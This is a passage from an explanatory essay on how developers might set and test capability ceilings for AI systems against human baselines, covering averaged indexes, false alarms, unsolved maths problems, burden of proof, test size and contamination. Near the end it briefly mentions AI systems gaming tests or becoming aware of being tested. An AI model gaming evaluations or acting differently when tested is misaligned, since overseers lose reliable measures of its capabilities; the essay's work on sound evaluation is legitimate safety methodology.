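Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 on software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. A developer who set a ceiling of 165 on the overall index would have allowed Fable 5.1 and blocked Astra, even though Fable 5.1 scored above 165 on software engineering and Astra scored below it.

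An average can also hide how often a system beats people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public ARC-AGI-3 games and matched or beat the human baseline on 66 per cent of those, or about 94 levels, just over half the total. Its score was only 59.4 per cent because it got nothing for the levels it didn't finish. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the agent would probably do worse on the official test.

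Testing each skill separately avoids this but produces false alarms. Suppose the ceiling covers ten skills, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a breach when the system is exactly at the ceiling. The chance that at least one test reports a breach is then 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the developer retests any flagged skill on new tasks and declares a breach only when both tests report one, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. The developer should hold the system back until the retest is finished.

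### The best who ever lived

If the ceiling is set at the best individual human, testers can't measure it by recruiting that person. Some candidates, such as von Neumann, are dead, the best living specialist in a field may refuse, and one person's score on one day is a poor measure of their ability. Testers also run out of hard enough questions. FrontierMath problems have known answers, so somebody has already solved each of them, and a perfect score shows only that the system has caught up with the people who solved the problems.

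Unsolved problems are a possible substitute. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) asked AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent). In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 major problems, all from an unreleased model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Mathematicians still have to assess them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said people should treat claims about single agents solving problems in one go as unverified until others can repeat the results.

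A solution to an open problem is strong evidence of a breach only if able people have tried hard to solve that problem. Some problems are open only because nobody has spent a month on them, and a system at the level of a good mathematician might solve those first by being tireless. Bloom picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, which reduces this risk. A score of zero proves little, because a system could be better than every living mathematician at most things and still fail on all 68.

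Testing is harder in subjects without a proof checker. When a system's work is beyond what the judges could produce, they may not be able to tell whether it is slightly better than theirs, much better, or wrong. A ceiling set at the median worker or the credentialed expert avoids this problem, because plenty of people are more capable than that and can write the questions and mark the answers.

### Declaring a breach

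A system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches or exceeds human efficiency, averaged over all the private games, on games it is seeing for the first time. This rule is sensible for announcing an achievement, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that AI has caught up. For a safety ceiling, the developer should instead have to show that the system is still below the reference human.

In practice, this means comparing the human score with the top of the model's uncertainty range. In the 2025 contest, o4-mini-medium's raw score was above the average team's. If the test required proof that the model had exceeded the ceiling, it would not show a breach, because the bottom of the model's range is 10 per cent. If it required proof that the model was below the ceiling, the model would fail even with the pooled score of all eight teams as the ceiling, because the top of its range is 42 per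 cent and the pooled score is 35 per cent.

The cautious rule gives a developer a reason to run a large test, since more tasks narrow the range. If the human score is 50 per cent and the model's true rate is 60 per cent, a test with 23 tasks and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would detect the difference only about one time in four. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 150 tasks, or more if the human score is uncertain.

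No developer will repeat a test of that size after every change to a prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues used nine human comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person. Their automatic grader agreed with the human judges 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent among the judges themselves, so it could do the routine checks. The developer would bring back the human judges before each release and whenever the automatic score moved by more than a set amount. Testing only on a fixed schedule isn't enough, because models crossed the human range on ARC-AGI-2 so quickly.

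Tests also become less useful over time. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that models had nearly saturated even its enlarged task set. Questions leak into training data too. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier benchmark, the model used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of advice on AI testing, lists steps to take before a test begins, including checks for such contamination, for gaming and for awareness of being tested, and a pilot run to calibrate the human baseline.

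The reference humans also need retesting, but only if the ceiling is meant to change with their performance. In August 2026, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 per cent in April. Epoch AI banned generative AI in its 2025 contest, and a contest that allowed it today would measure the combined performance of mathematicians and models. If a developer defines the reference human as of 2025, it should keep the 2025 scores and rules, and store enough unused questions to compare new models with those scores for as long as the ceiling is in force.
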